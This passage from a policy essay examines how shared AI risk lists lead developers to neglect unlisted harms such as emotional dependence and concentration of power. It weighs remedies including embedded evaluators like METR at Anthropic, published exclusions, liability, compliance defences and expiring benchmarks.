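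Gaikwad's other precedent is drug testing. From 1977 to 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early-phase trials, so researchers collected data on doses and side effects mostly from men. The agency then issued a guideline that trials should routinely include women. Gaikwad concludes that goodwill was not enough in either field, and that outside evaluators need mandates and recurring budgets.

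He chose cases where the outsiders turned out to be right. These cases show that people with different training can find a gap that insiders missed, but not how often this happens or how many outsiders searched and found nothing.

His proposal for scoring evaluators is more directly useful. He would score how thoroughly they search a known set of harms separately from how quickly they find uncatalogued categories. An evaluator paid for each flaw has good reason to stay with known harms, where automated tools find flaws quickly and cheaply. A separate score would give evaluators a reason to look beyond familiar harms. But they could game it, for example by splitting a known risk into three and reporting each part as new.

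Current proposals in Britain mostly divide powers rather than risks among overseers. The Commons committee proposes that ministers decide which risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator enforce the rules. All three would work from the same definitions of unacceptable harm. The human rights committee prefers a single oversight body. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single regulator could treat all sectors the same way and lack specialist knowledge of fields such as health care. They write for a law firm with business clients, but their concern also applies to unlisted risks, because a health regulator might notice a harm to patients that a central body had no category for.

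Governments are moving toward more shared safety criteria internationally. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the prime minister wants the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI safety in November 2027, and that the AI Security Institute is expected to publish proposed technical standards. Common standards for testing listed risks would not harm work on unlisted ones, provided that each country stayed free to check for risks outside the list.

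### What embedded evaluators may examine

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic has since given six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR may assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and that Anthropic staff may talk to METR's researchers much as they would to colleagues.

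Those terms don't confine METR to the shared criteria. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission, though Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute those redactions publicly without revealing what they cover.

The evaluators are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The ban on customer data protects privacy, but it hinders research on some unlisted risks. Testers can check whether a model helps with biological weapons by questioning it themselves, but emotional dependence shows up over weeks of real conversations, and influence operations show up across many accounts. Unless Anthropic gives METR anonymized summaries, METR's researchers will find these harms much harder to study than the listed ones.

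Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower tasks. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is due to work on evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended. METR's sample framework listed only the EU's four risks. The arrangement gives outsiders far more access, but so far it has done little to bring in people who look for different risks. Experts told Reuters they were also concerned about the evaluators' independence, because developers choose them. A company is unlikely to choose an evaluator who specialises in a risk it would rather not discuss.

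Six people also have limited time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell says they will spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, so something will go unreviewed. Krell works for a security company and may favour more auditing, but his point about limited capacity is hard to dispute. If METR has to choose which risks to review, it will probably choose the ones it already knows.

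An embedded evaluator may help most with unlisted risks by recording how much staff effort goes to each risk. A Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), says that dozens of people from Anthropic's technical teams have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow. Those totals don't show which risks the new staff work on or whether any of them came from other safety projects. An evaluator who can see what employees see could find out and publish the figures every six months.

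According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. Such a law could also specify who appoints the evaluators and reserve some positions for people who study risks outside the shared criteria.

### Saying what a test leaves out

Overseers and developers could state what each test or framework does not cover. Gaikwad proposes listing the languages, jurisdictions and uses that every benchmark does and does not represent. Such statements would not directly reward work on unlisted risks, but they would give customers, journalists and courts information to act on and make it harder for a company to call a model safe because it passed tests for four risks.

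Saeri and colleagues propose that companies report on a standard set of AI risks, plus others matched to their sector and their role in developing or using AI. For example, if a hospital and a shop use the same image-recognition model, the hospital should report whether it works less well on dark skin, and the shop should report whether fraudsters can fool it when they return goods. Companies would also state which measures address each risk.

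Matching the list to a developer's role helps less with frontier developers. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed held general-purpose developers highly responsible for nearly all of the 24 risks, so the list for that role would include almost every risk. That would solve the problem of omissions, but developers would have to write nearly 24 sections, most of which could be boilerplate.

Climate reporting offers some encouragement. After the UK required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. But investors can see whether a company has improved because emissions are measured in tonnes, and concentration of power has no comparable unit. The Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting framework for AI developers, may be a closer comparison. Saeri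 and colleagues describe it as voluntary, self-attested and unverified.

A list of exclusions can also serve as a disclaimer. A developer that truthfully writes "we do not test for emotional dependence" may feel it has done enough. The statement is more useful if the developer must also give a reason for the exclusion and a date for reconsidering it.

### Paying for harm that nobody listed

A court can hold a developer responsible for a harm that no overseer had thought of, so the prospect of a lawsuit rewards work on unlisted risks, though it does little about AI-assisted seizures of power. If the prospect of a lawsuit doubled the reward for work on unlisted risks in the 100-unit example, the split would be 69/31, the same as with random checks.

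A compliance defence could undo this by protecting developers that met the shared criteria from lawsuits, even over risks the criteria leave out. If half the original reward for unlisted work had come from the fear of lawsuits, removing that fear would make the listed reward six times the unlisted one. The developer would then put 97 units into listed work and fewer than three into unlisted work.

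Amodei opposes such a defence. He writes in the essay Mowshowitz quotes that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability". He wants companies to pay in proportion to their fault when they fail to take reasonable care, but he does not believe liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. The Commons committee also includes inadequate liability and routes to redress among the ten weaknesses it lists.

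Dean Ball gives liability a larger role. His October 2025 proposal, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, relies on existing common law to compensate people for harm, and would require large developers to publish their approach to safety and their models' intended behaviour. It would also stop states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years. Courts would then be the main source of pressure on developers to address risks that federal rules left out, and states could do less to extend the list of covered risks.

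Companies have a fair argument for some defence based on compliance, since a developer that follows detailed rules on biological weapons might reasonably object if a jury later decides that the rules were too weak. Lawmakers could meet that objection by limiting the defence to the harm a rule was meant to prevent. Following those rules might then help a developer in a case about biological weapons, but not in one about a child's dependence on its chatbot.

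Even without a formal defence, the list could influence a court. A judge deciding what reasonable care requires may look at what other developers do, and if they all follow the same list, neglecting an unlisted risk will look normal. Lawsuits might also discourage the open-ended search that the EU Code requires. A memo that identifies a risk becomes evidence that the company knew about it, so lawyers may advise staff not to write one. A duty to search works better with liability if courts treat a company that searched honestly and acted on what it found more leniently than one that never searched.

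### Tests and lists that expire

Gasser and colleagues propose that every major evaluation framework include a sunset clause, making its benchmarks invalid unless someone periodically shows that they still work. They also propose a standing body to watch for signs of decay, such as sudden near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, or test results that improve while real-world outcomes do not.

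An expiry date helps with unlisted risks only if the review also reconsiders which risks are listed. Gasser and colleagues want this kind of review, which they call "double loop learning", a term from the management theorist Chris Argyris. In single loop learning, reviewers only replace a worn-out benchmark with a harder one, while in double loop learning they also question the assumptions that made the old benchmark seem adequate. The American car-safety institute did something like this when it added its small-overlap test.

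They also recommend replacing a single score with several measures that constrain one another. An automated hiring system, for instance, might need separate measures of accuracy, equal selection rates across groups, and stability with new kinds of applicants, so that a developer could not hide a decline in one behind a gain in another. For frontier AI, Gasser and colleagues point to six categories of monitoring from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Dependence on chatbots might fit under one of these, human factors, and concentration of power under another, large-scale impacts. However, this approach still leaves out any risk that no one measures, and developers with more measures to satisfy may have less time for anything else.

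Expiry dates on safety criteria can also weaken work on the risks they list. If a test for biological weapons expires before its replacement is ready, developers lose a reason to work on a risk widely considered grave. To avoid that, busy officials may renew the old framework unchanged. One solution is to keep the old test in force if the review runs late, but publish the delay.

| Remedy | Why a developer would do more unlisted work | Where tried or proposed | Likely failure |
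|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended duty to search | It must show that it looked | EU Code; UK human rights committee | A short search that finds nothing |
| Random subject | Any risk might come up | Announced dates studied in air monitoring; random subjects hypothetical here | Checks too rare, or no usable test |
| Different overseers | One of them may check the risk | Precedents in cryptography and medicine | Similar people choose similar risks |
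| Published exclusions | Customers and courts can see the gap | Saeri and colleagues; Gaikwad | Boilerplate or disclaimers |
| Liability | It pays for harm, listed or not | Existing tort law; Amodei and Ball | No identifiable victim, or a broad compliance defence |
| Expiry and plural metrics | Reviewers may add the risk | Gasser and colleagues | Renewal without a real review |

### Would open duties weaken protection against the worst risks?

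An official who wants to fine a company for missing a risk has to show that the company should have found it, which is much harder than showing that it skipped a required test. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) object more generally to plans that tackle safety, bias, accuracy and privacy at once, because many of these goals conflict. They warn that rules written without regard to whether companies can comply may at best look useful but have little effect, and may at worst do harm.

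Open duties also use scarce staff. If the listed risk is three times as severe as the unlisted one, the best split is 90/10, and the random check that moves the developer to 69/31 reduces severity-weighted protection by about 3.5%. An overseer confident that the list contains the worst risks has good reason to resist such a check.

A fixed core with a smaller open part answers much of this objection. The core could be mandatory outside testing that covers cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, like the testing The Decoder reports Amodei called for earlier in 2026. Developers would spend a modest share of their effort on the open part. Suppose this moves the split between the listed and the unlisted risk from 90/10 to 80/20. Weighted protection then falls by only 1% if the overseers are right that the listed risk is three times as grave, and rises by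 6% if the two risks are equally grave.

The loss is so small because the last ten units of listed work add little. The exact percentages depend on the square-root assumption and on there being only one unlisted risk. Twenty units spread over ten unlisted risks would give each only two, which is too little to provide much protection. The open part is therefore better spent finding out which unlisted risks are serious, so that overseers can move those into the core.

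Specifying the steps of a search makes a rule that requires developers to look for unlisted risks less vague, even though the result of the search is unknown. An overseer can require a developer to name the people who searched, consult outsiders with specified backgrounds, list the risks it considered and give reasons for each one it rejected. An official can check that the developer met these requirements, and an embedded evaluator can compare the developer's account with what the staff did.

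The EU Code already combines a fixed core with an open part, but it lets the company decide which further risks count as systemic. An outside evaluator could review the risks a company rejects and publish any disagreements. If a company had dismissed concentration of power in two sentences, the evaluator could ask whether anyone had tested whether the model would help with a coup.
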